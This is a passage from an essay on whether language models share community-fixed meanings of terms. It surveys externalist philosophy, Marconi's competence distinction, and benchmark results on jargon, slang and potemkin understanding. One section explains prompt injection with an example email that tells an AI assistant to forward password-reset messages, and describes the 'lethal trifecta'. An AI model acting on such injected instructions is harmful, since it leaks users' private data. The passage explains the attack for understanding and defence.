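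O'Madagain's own answer draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory of the extended mind. In a version of their best-known example, a man writes down the route to a museum in a notebook and consults it where other people would consult their memory. O'Madagain argues that another person can likewise store the knowledge behind a concept. Suppose a neighbour tells him that artichokes cure arthritis, and he knows only that an artichoke is some kind of vegetable. He can still go to the grocer and ask which ones are the artichokes. If a reliable neighbour had told him the same thing in Uzbek, he could have believed that what she said was true, but he would not have known what to do about it.

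People who share the work in this way can know more between them. In O'Madagain's example, Delilah, a doctor, and Harriet, a horticulturalist, decide to memorise an encyclopedia of herbal medicine in which every entry connects a medical condition with a plant. Suppose each has room for 500 entries if she also learns to identify everything in them. They will learn the same 500 if both start at A, but 1,000 between them if they start at opposite ends. Delilah can already identify the diseases, and Harriet the plants. If each skips learning to identify the things in the other's field, and this halves the room an entry takes up, they can store 2,000 between them. Doctors do something similar when they prescribe medicines that only the pharmacist could pick out from a shelf.

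This is compatible with Cappelen and Deutsch's view. Being able to pick out an artichoke is knowledge about artichokes, and the shopper depends on the grocer for it in the same way whether the grocer's mind or the word's history determines what "artichoke" refers to. The argument explains why half-understood words are useful and what a speaker needs to benefit from them. The shopper had to know roughly what kind of thing an artichoke is and who could tell him the rest. Ned is wrong about what kind of thing his word refers to, so he might well take his questions to a nose specialist.

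### A model that does not defer

If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, "the model should defer to doctors about arthritis" is a rule about belief and evidence. A model that ignored the medical literature and repeated forum posts about arthritis in the muscles would still mean what everyone else means by "arthritis", but it would be wrong more often.

However, their argument does not prove that a model's words refer. Alfred does not intend to preserve a name's reference, but he has other intentions, such as the intention to complain about a baby. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept everything about Alfred and still deny that something with no intentions at all can mean anything. The example does undermine the narrower objection that a model cannot share a community's word because it cannot defer to the community.

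Suppose instead that sharing a word's meaning does require openness to correction. A developer could test a model for this by correcting it and seeing whether it accepts the correction. But a model might agree with a pharmacist that aspirin is not an antibiotic, and then agree just as readily with the next user who says that it is. That model would be open to correction in a sense, but this would not make it more reliable. The accuracy of its answers depends on whether it defers to people who know more about the subject than it does.

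Deciding who counts as an expert is also a practical problem, because a good source on a thing may not be a good source on the word for it. A medical paper in Mandarin can be as good a source on inflamed joints as one in English, but it cannot show whether English-speaking doctors would call a particular complaint "arthritis". A dictionary can help with the word but may contain little about the disease. The paper that introduced a named technique is evidence of both how the technique works and what its name means. Slang has no experts, and believing a group's members about what a slang word means is close to letting them decide its meaning.

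A model may therefore have to follow one group for the meaning of a word and another for the facts. If a cook asks how long berries keep in the fridge, the model should include strawberries but not bananas, whatever botanists call them. But it should take the storage times from someone who has studied how quickly strawberries spoil, even if that person would never call a strawberry a berry.

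## Whether using a term correctly amounts to understanding it

Burge's patient has only a partial understanding of "arthritis", yet most of what he says with the word is true. If he only ever talked about his wrists and fingers, nobody would notice the mistake. The same could happen with a model that has learned a term from thousands of ordinary sentences. It helps to separate four things a speaker may be able to do with a word, such as "antibiotic":

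- Referring: saying something that is true or false of antibiotics. The museum visitor who calls her aspirin an antibiotic can do this.
- Defining: explaining that an antibiotic is a drug that kills bacteria or stops them growing.
- Inferring: concluding that an antibiotic will not cure a cold, because viruses cause colds.
- Applying: telling whether a drug one has not come across before is an antibiotic.

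If externalists are right, referring is the easiest of the four abilities, because it depends mainly on the word's history. A model's answers can't show whether it refers, because externalists and sceptics expect the same answers. Researchers can test the other three without first agreeing about reference.

### The armchair zoologist and the cat lover

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Diego Marconi studied language-processing programs and wondered why it seemed so clear that they did not really understand language. His book *Lexical Competence* (1997) answers this by looking at what human speakers can do. According to Casati's 1998 review, Marconi divides a speaker's command of a word into inferential competence, the ability to connect the word with other words, and referential competence, the ability to apply it to things. An armchair zoologist may know everything that can be inferred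 from the word "cat" but be unable to recognise a cat, while a cat lover may tell many kinds of cat apart but know almost nothing about how the word relates to others.

Some patients can find synonyms for "cat" but cannot name a cat in front of them, while others name cats correctly but can't define the word. According to the review *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence*, such evidence is consistent with two brain systems that work independently.

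Defining a term and drawing inferences with it belong to inferential competence, and applying it to things belongs to referential competence. Despite its name, referential competence is not necessary for referring. Putnam could refer to elms even though he couldn't pick one out.

Marconi used the distinction to explain John Searle's Chinese room. In Casati's version, Maria, who speaks only Italian, receives Chinese symbols through one window, looks them up in an Italian manual, and passes other symbols out through a second window. The symbols coming in are questions and the ones going out are correct answers, but Maria does not understand Chinese. Marconi thinks this is because nothing in the room can recognise the things the symbols are about. He would say the same of a program that answers questions, summarises and translates but cannot recognise anything.

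That seems too strict for community-fixed terms. Marconi points out that non-zoologists can recognise a cat, so referential competence can't belong only to experts. But most people can't recognise molybdenum, and many couldn't pick out an antibiotic. If they understand these words at all, they do so without much referential competence.

Some words apply to texts. A model without a camera can only connect "cat" with descriptions of cats, but when someone gives it a poem and asks whether it is a sonnet, it can examine the poem itself. The same is true of contracts, computer programs and many named techniques, because people can write them out in full.

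Casati doubts that recognition is enough for understanding. He imagines Maria working in a warehouse, where she receives orders in Chinese and uses a manual to find the right object. The chairs are the only red things there, and the dogs are the only animals with collars. Somebody keeps the manual up to date, so Maria never makes a mistake. But she does not know that one of the symbols means "dog". For all she knows, it could apply to a cat with a collar.

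Maria would pass any test that used the warehouse's own stock, but she would fail if a tester brought in a cat with a collar before anyone had updated the manual. So a test of whether a model can apply a word should include cases unlike those it has probably seen, with wrong answers that a shortcut would tend to produce.

### Medical jargon in hospital notes

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares two models on terms from patients' health records. One is a general-purpose model, and the other, UltraMedical, is a version with further training on medical text. Both have only 8 billion parameters and belong to the Llama 3.1 family, which Meta released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

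In the definition task, Keng and Sun gave the models a term, a passage from a record in which it occurred, and five definitions. The four wrong definitions belonged to other terms and were as similar as possible to the right one without nearly duplicating it. For "aorta", the right choice was "The main trunk of the systemic arteries", and the others described other large blood vessels. A model that guessed would score 20%.

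In the other task, the models had to say whether a term in a passage was jargon, meaning that a layperson would probably not understand it. Half the items were jargon, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | General model | UltraMedical | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Spotting jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The medical model did worse on both tasks, more clearly on spotting jargon. The difference on definitions is within the margin of error, and it shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The safer conclusion is that medical training did not help with definitions, rather than that it did harm.

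On that task, the two models made opposite mistakes. Keng and Sun looked at the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. The general model was wrong on 197 of these, and in all but one it had mistaken jargon for ordinary language. For instance, it missed "dressings" in a note about surgery and "compression" as a treatment for diseased veins. UltraMedical was wrong on 368, and in all but one it had mistaken an ordinary word, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", for jargon. It seems to have relied more on the medical setting than on the word itself.

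There is some reason to doubt the answer key, however. All the terms, even those the key counts as ordinary, came from a collection in which experts had marked words that would be hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary if an automatic comparison found its medical definition close enough to a non-medical definition in Wiktionary. UltraMedical's answer that "vaccination" is jargon was therefore marked wrong, though it matched the experts' judgment. Some of the poor scores may come from such cases.

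UltraMedical was also overconfident on both tasks. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. UltraMedical was right less often than its confidence implied, especially when its confidence was high, while the general model was better calibrated. A patient or doctor who relied on UltraMedical's confidence would be misled most by its high-confidence answers.

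Keng and Sun then examined which parts of each network contributed to the answers. Much the same parts mattered in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to those that favoured the answer "jargon". One of these parts was among the best at choosing definitions, yet it also pushed UltraMedical towards calling "tablet" and "addiction" jargon. When Keng and Sun adjusted the weights, which reduced that part's contribution to nothing, the score for spotting jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. So the same internal machinery can help with one task and hurt another, which is a reason to test abilities separately. (With only one pair of models, Keng and Sun could not show that the medical text itself caused the difference.)

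Choosing a definition tests inferential competence, while spotting jargon mostly tests whether a model can identify what its readers will not know. A model that summarises a medical record for a patient needs both abilities.

### Chinese slang and the forms behind it

The origin of a slang term is often unclear from the term itself. Chinese internet users write "886" for "bye-bye" because the digits sound like it when read aloud. They also write "river crab" (河蟹) for the similar-sounding "harmony" (和谐), a euphemism for censorship. In *CNEO-BENCH*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 4,759 such new words and phrases and tested 18 models on them.

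The models had to define each expression without any context. Another model graded the definitions, and it agreed with human judges 95% of the time on a sample of 1,000. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, got 67.74% right, GPT-5.1 got 50.89%, and most of the models scored under 40%. Three native speakers who knew internet slang averaged 85.63% on a sample of the expressions and outscored Kimi-K2.5 in all nine categories. Some of the speakers' mistakes were on expressions they had never seen. Zhao and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models may be able to score higher.

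The models also had to recover the original form of the 429 expressions based on similar sounds or numbers, or on splitting a character into its parts. For example, they had to turn "river crab" back into "harmony". They often failed even when they had defined the expression correctly. Among the Chinese sound-based expressions that each model had defined correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to recover the original form of 24.2%, Kimi-K2.5 of 27.9% and Google's Gemma3-27B of 54.1%. Failure rates were often higher for split characters, but there were only 23 of those.

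Zhao and colleagues suggest that training text rarely connects slang with its original form, so models learn what an expression means without learning where it came from. Their own examples count against this as a full explanation, because the models gave the original form when defining an expression but failed to give it when the task required it. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained that "river crab" sounds like the word for "harmony", and gave that word, but answered "delete" when it had to supply the original. Kimi-K2.5 similarly explained that 石乐志 sounds like 失了智, "lost one's wits", but then answered 失智, "dementia".

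These results show a gap between describing an expression and recovering its form, but the gap may exaggerate how much the models failed to understand. The wording of the task may be partly responsible. For expressions based on sound, the instructions told models to prefer the most common and natural everyday expression, which could encourage a paraphrase. An answer also counted only if it matched the original exactly, so Kimi-K2.5 lost the point for "3q", which imitates the English "thank you", when it answered with the Chinese for "thank you".

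Another of the tasks probably made the models look more capable than they were. It used 850 existing words that had acquired a new sense, such as the Chinese for "fish farming", which can now mean keeping several romantic prospects at once. Models had to pick which of four sentences used the new sense. Gemma3-4B, a small model, got 91.04% right, although it could define only 19.29% of the same words.

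The model could have chosen correctly without knowing the new sense. In Zhao and colleagues' example, three sentences are about raising fish, and the fourth is about a woman who flirts with several people. Anyone who knows the ordinary meaning can pick the odd one out. As in Maria's warehouse, the right choice depends on a convenient difference between the options. A harder version would include several sentences about romance, only some of which used the expression correctly.

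### Potemkin understanding

A teacher will usually assume that a student who can explain what a haiku is can also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is reasonable for people but not for models, and explain why in mathematical terms.

Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so the set of interpretations they might have, F_h, is small. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the middle line wrong every time.

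If people misunderstand a term only in certain ways, a few well-chosen texts can show whether a person understands it. A person who interprets the term correctly in all of those texts must interpret it correctly everywhere. A smallest set of texts that works this way is called a keystone, and a well-designed exam relies on the same principle. But a model may misinterpret the term in a way no person would. It could then interpret every text in the keystone correctly and still get others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the false fronts known as Potemkin villages.

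Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could apply concepts they had defined correctly, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They took a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding, and the models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. They then had the models sort examples from non-examples, produce examples that met extra conditions, and edit texts to fit or not fit the concept.

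For concepts that a model had defined correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues reported failure rates of 0.55 for sorting, 0.40 for producing examples and 0.40 for editing. Since a model could get half of the sorting questions right by guessing, they doubled the error rate for that task, so that 1 means no better than chance. The models sorted about 28% of the examples wrongly, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined correctly.

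In an example from "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", GPT-4o explained correctly that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates two rhymes, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. The paper treats this as a combination of answers that no human would give. But a person who had to write the line in one go might also choose a word that didn't rhyme and notice afterwards, though she would usually go back and change it.

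The researchers also checked whether models still accepted their own examples when given them back. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in about 32% of cases. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in only about 2%. These rates follow a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, which undid the doubling in the published scores and pointed out that reasoning models were more coherent. But reasoning models were not better on everything. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3.

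In another test, which was automated, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The answers and grades conflicted 31% of the time, which is doubled to give the reported score of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this score as a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong when the two conflict. But a single slip can cause a conflict. In their example, Claude invented a person who says "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers", correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. That may show a poor grasp of "third cousin", or only a mistake in counting generations.

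There are other reasons for caution:

- Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. They only give examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make.
- Some tasks required more than the concept. For instance, a model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, that had an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A failure could come from keeping track of the numbers.
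- For psychological biases, the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post. Whether a worried boyfriend shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of judgement.
- The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The rates should not be read as estimates for current systems.

Even with these reservations, a good definition was weak evidence that these models could apply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated harder keystone exams, which required several correctly sorted examples as well as the definition, and found only modest gains. They counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. This is a demanding standard, since a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

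### People who think they know what a word means

The argument about potemkins depends on human understanding being orderly. That may be true of students who have prepared for an exam, but everyday knowledge of words is patchier. García Velasco (2007), in *Lexical Competence and Functional Discourse Grammar*, doubts that speakers share detailed definitions of most words. Piantadosi and Kidd estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning across speakers.

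People rarely notice these differences, perhaps because they overestimate how well they know what words mean, as Kominsky and Keil found in *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings*. A shopper may feel that she knows how an elm differs from a beech when she knows only that they differ and that other people could tell her how.

This is not the same as potemkin understanding. Kominsky and Keil compared what people know about words with what they think they know, while Mancoridis and colleagues compared models' definitions with their use of the concepts. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech usually can't give a good definition of either. When she tries to explain the difference, she and her listener both find out that she doesn't know it. A model's fluent definition removes this warning, and people who are used to judging one another by their explanations may trust the model too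 much. (Whether the model itself can tell that it doesn't know a term is a separate question.)

Experts also limit the harm when people overestimate how well they understand a word. Someone who overrates her knowledge of "antibiotic" still has to get antibiotics from a pharmacist, who knows which drugs they are. A model's answer from memory gets no such check unless the model looks the term up or an expert reads the answer.

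### What grasping a term should require

Marconi ends by treating a machine's understanding as a matter of degree. Casati worries that an arbitrary decision could then settle whether machines understand language. But the decision need not be arbitrary if it depends on what someone wants the model to do.

To pass on a question about a term, a model only needs to be able to refer to something with the term and know roughly what kind of thing that is. This is little more than O'Madagain's shopper had when he asked the grocer for artichokes.

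Explaining a term to a newcomer takes a correct definition and some sense of which other words the newcomer won't know. Recovering the original form matters to a translator who has to explain a pun, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a message was friendly.

Giving advice requires inference as well as correct definitions. A model could correctly define both "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" as medicines for pain and fever, and still fail to warn a patient who is taking both that they are the same drug.

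Judging whether a term fits a case requires applying its definition, not just repeating it. Suppose a student shows a model code that draws half-sized samples without replacement, and asks whether it is a bootstrap. A model that correctly defines the bootstrap as drawing with replacement, but then tells her the code is one, does not understand the term well enough to help her.

Saying without qualification that a model grasps a community-fixed term should mean that it can draw the right inferences and apply the term to new cases. Being able to refer to something is too little, since Luke could refer to Peano after hearing one misleading sentence about him. Being able to define the term isn't enough either, as the potemkin results show, and it isn't strictly necessary, because people use many words competently without being able to define them. Both inference and application are needed because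 someone can have one ability without the other. Maria applied her symbols perfectly but could not have said what followed from them, while the armchair zoologist knew what follows from "cat" but could not find one.

When applying a word requires sight or instruments, it is fair to test a text-only model on written descriptions. A metallurgist can't be expected to identify gold over the telephone, but she should be able to say what a given test result means. Models should be judged against what competent members of the community can do. The human scores on Chinese slang are useful because they allow that comparison, and the lack of such scores for potemkins is a weakness.

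The people who use a slang expression may never have written a definition of it, so asking the model for one can be a poor test. A better test would be to have the model use the expression in a new sentence and see whether those people accept it.

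## Whether a meaning can be guessed from the word and its context

People who share an expression have usually heard it many times. An outsider, or a language model whose training text rarely contained the expression, may have to guess its meaning from only the word itself and the sentence it appears in. This usually works for some kinds of term, but for others the obvious guess is wrong.

### Labels that invite the wrong guess

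People who hear "existential risk" for the first time are likely to think it means a risk of human extinction. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both define it more broadly. Bostrom includes the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential. Ord includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia it never escapes, both of which people could survive. Even people who work on these risks sometimes use the term to mean only extinction.

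Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use "unilateralist's curse" for something narrower than what the phrase sounds like, which is the general danger that somebody will do something terrible alone. Suppose ten well-meaning scientists could each publish a risky result, and each relies on her own estimate of whether that would do good. The most optimistic may publish even if the other nine think it unwise, so publication happens more often than it should. A terrorist who acts alone is not an example of the curse.

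The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022 for a weakness in programs built on language models. He named it after SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. Programs built on language models can have the same flaw because they combine the developer's trusted instructions with text from elsewhere. An attacker could, for example, send an email telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward any password-reset messages. But as Willison explains in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), many people had never heard of SQL injection and assumed that prompt injection meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which he calls jailbreaking. That guess doesn't fit the email example, where the user hasn't typed anything hostile.

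Willison concluded that people who hear a new term "take a guess" at its meaning rather than look for the original definition, and that if one meaning seems obvious, they assume it is right. He therefore picked his next label, "the lethal trifecta", because nobody could guess what it meant. It refers to a system that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. People who hear the name can tell only that there are three bad things, and Willison hoped they would look up what they were. He has since said that the term seems to be keeping its meaning much better than "prompt injection" did. This is only his impression of his own coinages, but it makes sense that people would make fewer confident mistakes about a label with no obvious meaning.

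A clear definition does not always stop people from guessing a term's meaning wrongly. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for having an AI write code without caring about the result. By late March, Willison was complaining that people used it for any programming with an AI's help, and he blamed readers who had not finished Karpathy's post. In 2006, the programmer Martin Fowler had named this process "semantic diffusion", in which a term's definition weakens as it spreads beyond the people who coined it. Karpathy was more relaxed, and replied that definitions would take time to settle and that he rarely went "full out" himself. Most people likewise inferred that "prompt engineering" was a pretentious name for typing, though Willison had hoped it would convey how hard it is to write reliable prompts.

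This makes it harder to say what a model should answer. Once a wrong guess has spread, the model's training text contains both the guess and the definition, and perhaps the guess more often. If the model then explains prompt injection as any hostile prompt, it describes how many people use the term. On Evans's view of names, the popular use might take over completely, as happened with "Madagascar". But a security engineer who wants to protect an email assistant needs the sense that Willison gave the term. A model that had never seen the term and had only the label to go on would probably make the same wrong guess.

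### Familiar words with a second meaning

Many slang terms are ordinary words, so a reader may not notice that there is a meaning to guess. Players of the online game World of Warcraft write sentences like "Before we pull the second boss", where to pull a boss is to start the fight with it. Kruk, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, hid the word "pull" and had small models fill the gap. One model put "reach" and a version with further training on the game's forum put "kill", both of which fit the sentence.

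*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) tests how much a fuller sentence helps, and how much it helps to name the community. Denitto and Savoldi compiled 118 terms that LGBTQIA+ communities use, then searched almost 186,000 entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can define slang, for sentences containing them. They found 3,184, but in 1,833 of these, more than half, the word had an unrelated meaning. "Bear", for instance, often meant the animal. After removing these and any harmful or vulgar examples, they had 1,024 sentences covering 77 of the terms, which they call SLANG-Q.

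Denitto and Savoldi asked four models to define the terms under four conditions. The prompt gave either the term alone or the term with one of the sentences, and it cast the model either as a general language expert or as an expert on queer internet slang. The slang-expert prompt also described the term as queer slang. The researchers scored each definition by how much wording it shared, in the same order, with reference definitions. The table gives the range of scores across the models, where 1 means identical wording.

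| | General prompt | Prompt naming queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Term alone | 0.14–0.16 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Term and sentence | 0.16–0.18 | 0.16–0.18 |

The differences look trivial, and they were just as small on a second measure that compares meaning rather than wording, where every model scored 0.85 or 0.86. But shared wording doesn't reliably show whether a definition is correct, since a wrong definition can share more words with the reference than a correct one. The paper's "human" score of 0.48 for shared wording is not a fair target either, because it comes from comparing the reference definitions with shorter versions that GPT-5.5 made from them.

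Denitto and Savoldi also read 200 of the definitions themselves. With only the term and the general prompt, 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's definitions and 28% of Llama 4 Scout's were wrong. With the sentence and the slang prompt, neither model got any wrong, although 10% of Llama's were only partly right. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" from the word alone, but both worked it out from the sentence.

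Claude may have had some help from memory, since it could often tell the original Urban Dictionary sentence from slightly altered copies. Llama 4 showed much less sign of having seen the sentences before, but improved almost as much. The cause of the improvement is more uncertain. Denitto and Savoldi read definitions only from the two most different conditions, so their error rates can't show whether the sentence or the community's name helped more. The automatic scores suggest that each helps on its own.

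Some definitions gave the main meaning but left out that a term came from Black or Latinx queer communities, or that it could be offensive when used by an outsider. One sentence of context seldom reveals either. The models also scored lowest on terms that several communities share, such as "slay" and "tea", for which naming one community helps less.

Naming the community also helps little if the model has not learned how its members talk. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) collected 377 slang phrases from Australian and Indian English, blanked out each phrase in sentences that used it, and had seven models fill it in. The models were right 2% of the time on average. Four of them were also tested with a prompt that named the variety of English, and averaged 4%. The same four averaged 49% when choosing from four options, where guessing would give 25%.

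These scores are a poor guide to current models because all seven models tested were small, with between 110 million and 8 billion parameters, and three dated from 2018 or 2019. The task was also the reverse of guessing what a word means, since the models had to supply the phrase missing from a sentence, and only an exact match counted as correct. One model answered "pie" where the missing phrase was "maggot bag", Australian slang for a meat pie. That answer fits the sentence and shows some understanding of it, whereas answering "heavy metal band" for "bogan", an unsophisticated person, shows a real misunderstanding.

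### New words and their parts

Readers can guess most of the meaning of some new words from their parts. An Indian English speaker who "prepones" a meeting moves it to an earlier time, as anyone who knows "postpone" can work out. The Korean word "hokangseu", which means a staycation in a hotel, is harder to guess. It joins the start of "hotel" to the end of the Korean form of the French "vacance", so a reader has to restore the missing syllables before she can use the parts.

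*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 words that Korean lexicographers had recorded as new and that had appeared in online news since 2020. On most of the tasks, the models averaged about 30 to 50 out of 100. They chose the right new word for a gap in a sentence 47% of the time, and their wrong answers were mostly words close to it in meaning or form. Scores varied widely among the models, seven of which had 32 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5.4 did much better at writing definitions, scoring 7.49 out of 10 from the word alone and 8.69 with an example of its use. Another model, Gemini, graded the definitions slightly more generously than a human expert did.

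The low scores are partly explained by the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training text stops. Without an example sentence, definition scores fell for more recent words. But Lee and colleagues point out that most of the models came out after a large share of the words had appeared, and suggest that new words may be too rare in the training text. The missing syllables in blends and abbreviations are another difficulty. When asked to name the words behind 396 of these, even GPT-5.4 scored only 50 out of 100. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 at this and at filling the gaps.

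A model's release date is only a rough guide to what it has read, because its training text ends some time before release. To account for this, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) dated 4,271 new Korean words in *KoAGE* and compared each date with each model's training cutoff, where the developer had published one. They tested 21 models, and the table gives the averages for the 13 commercial ones.

| | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after it |
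|---|---|---|
| Defining the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Defining it with one sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choosing the word for a gap, from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |

The first row supports Lee and colleagues, since the models could not define most of the words already in use before their cutoff. In the second row, one sentence of context added about 20 points for words the models had probably never seen. Even with that sentence, the best model on those words, Gemini 3 Flash, defined only 51.8% of them correctly, though partly right definitions were counted as wrong. The third row mostly shows that choosing from a list is easy, because models picked the right word 85.9% of the time even when they couldn't define it.

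Seeing a word in a sentence helped most when the word itself revealed least about its meaning. About two-thirds of the words from institutions were strings of nouns whose parts supply the meaning, while half of the colloquial words were blends and abbreviations. From the word alone, the commercial models defined 37% of the institutional words and 27% of the colloquial ones. Adding a sentence raised these figures by 13 percentage points for institutional words and at least 20 for colloquial ones, though colloquial words remained the hardest to define.

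A guess may also be hard to correct. Kim and colleagues asked models how a word was put together, first giving them the word alone and then adding its correct definition. The definition raised the commercial models' accuracy by 10.8 points for words from after the cutoff, but by only 3.3 points for older words. Kim and colleagues think the models had already settled on an analysis of the older words and stuck to it. The two groups contain different words, so the difference could have other causes. But people seem to behave similarly, judging by Willison's experience. He says nobody read the post he wrote to explain how prompt injection differs from jailbreaking.

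### Jokes that depend on an event

Some Chinese internet users describe crisp food as "treetree". The word comes from a livestreamer who ate on camera and pronounced the Chinese for "crunchy" that way. Nobody could work out its meaning or origin from the word alone. But a person who reads that some potato chips have "that treetree texture as soon as you bite into them" will probably guess that it means "crunchy". She can then use the word correctly without having heard of the livestreamer.

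Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?*, collected 1,458 such phrases, including this one, from an online encyclopedia of memes. They asked seven models from 2024 to explain what each phrase meant and where it came from, without seeing it used in a sentence. Human raters judged the answers for 240 of the phrases. They fully accepted 73.6% of the meanings given by DeepSeek-V3, the best model at explaining meanings, but only 35.4% of the origins it gave. For GPT-4o, the figures were 53.9% and 18.5%. Models often attributed a phrase to the wrong source, or gave an answer as vague as "social media".

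The hardest phrases to explain were abbreviations, puns on the sound of a word, and quotations from films, celebrities or public events. In a second test, the models chose one of five phrases to fill a gap in a sentence. DeepSeek-V3 got 79.1% right on quotations, close to the human average of 82.5%, so knowing when to use a famous line seems to be easier than knowing where it comes from. On puns it got only 71.3%, compared with 88.3% for humans. When Xie and colleagues added the meaning of each option, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 73.4% to 89.6%, so it mostly lacked the meaning of the phrases rather than the ability to fit them to a sentence.

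Jokes about the news depend even more on knowing what happened. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) reports that no model consistently explained any type of joke in a test of 600, which ranged from simple puns to topical jokes. Newer models may well do better, especially on jokes about events that people have since discussed at length.

A private in-joke should be harder to guess than any of these. Xie and colleagues dropped memes that none of their five annotators recognised, and Lee and colleagues left out expressions specific to one group. Suppose the friends of the man with the aardvark write "Napoleon got out again last night". An outsider can guess that Napoleon is a pet, most likely a dog or a cat. She won't think of an aardvark, and she can't tell from the sentence that she is wrong.

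### What a sentence can rule out

These results make more sense if guessing a meaning is a matter of comparing candidates. Let m₁ and m₂ be two possible meanings of a word, and s the sentence it came in. By Bayes' theorem,

P(m₁ | s) / P(m₂ | s) = P(m₁) / P(m₂) × P(s | m₁) / P(s | m₂).

The first ratio on the right is how likely the first meaning was relative to the second before anyone saw the sentence. The second ratio is how much more likely someone would be to write that sentence if they had the first meaning in mind than if they had the second.

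In gay slang, a "bear" is a large and usually hairy man. Suppose a reader first thinks the word is 50 times as likely to mean the animal as the man. She then reads "My boyfriend is a total bear", and judges that someone using the slang sense is 500 times as likely to write this as someone who means the animal. The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of the slang. If she had known that the word came from a gay forum, she might have favoured the slang before reading any sentence. That would explain why the sentence and the name of the community both seem to help in guessing what queer slang means.

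Someone who uses "prompt injection" in Willison's sense could easily write "The company fixed a prompt injection bug in its chatbot", and so could someone who uses it for any hostile prompt. The second ratio is close to 1, so the sentence leaves the odds about the same, and so would a hundred more like it. A reader could tell the two meanings apart only if the writer said where the hostile text came from. Security engineers writing for one another have little reason to say so, because their readers already know. Similarly, a reader can't tell which meaning of "existential risk" an article about pandemics uses unless the article mentions a catastrophe that people survive.

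In the aardvark example, the reader goes wrong before applying the formula. The formula can only compare meanings the reader has thought of, and the reader had not thought of "aardvark".

A guess from context is therefore most likely to be right when the parts of the word, or the name of the community, have already narrowed down the possible meanings. Context may add fewer points for a transparent word, as the Korean results show, but only because most of the meaning is already clear from the word itself. A guess is least likely to be right when the meaning depends on a definition or event that people don't mention when they use the word.

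### The case for guessing

Models should still guess what a word means from context. Kim and colleagues cite 1985 work by the psychologist William Nagy and others on how people learn much of their vocabulary incidentally, from context rather than definitions. Few people look up "slay" before using it, for example. People have an advantage over a model that sees a word once in a conversation, because they usually hear it again and can see how others react when they use it. But they still start with a guess, which this feedback helps them correct.

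Users also often want a guess. Someone who gets a message containing "lesbotorium" and asks what it means is better off with a good guess than with a refusal, but she needs to know that it is a guess. (The case is different if no community uses the term at all.) In Denitto and Savoldi's tests, Llama 4 often gave a disclaimer that it could not identify a term, then inferred a definition that was right or partly right. The disclaimer could lower its automatic score because the reference definitions contained nothing similar, but it would have been one of the more useful parts of the answer for a reader.

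Labeling a definition as a guess is most useful if the model also gives the reason for the guess. A model could say that "prompt injection" sounds like putting a hostile prompt into a chatbot, that it is going only by the name, and that security engineers may mean something narrower. The user then knows what to check and whom to ask. If the model states the same guess as a plain definition, she has no reason to check it and may pass it on. A model that gave many people the same confident guess might even change what a community means by a term, as Grindrod allows. Some of what those people later wrote might also end up in later models' training text.

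## Whether a model can tell an invented term from a real one

Unless a model looks up every word, it will turn to experts only when it detects that a term is unfamiliar. Invented terms are a convenient way to test whether it does, because nobody uses them. A model that explains what people mean by one must be wrong, and the tester can mark the answer without an expert.

### Licking a badger twice

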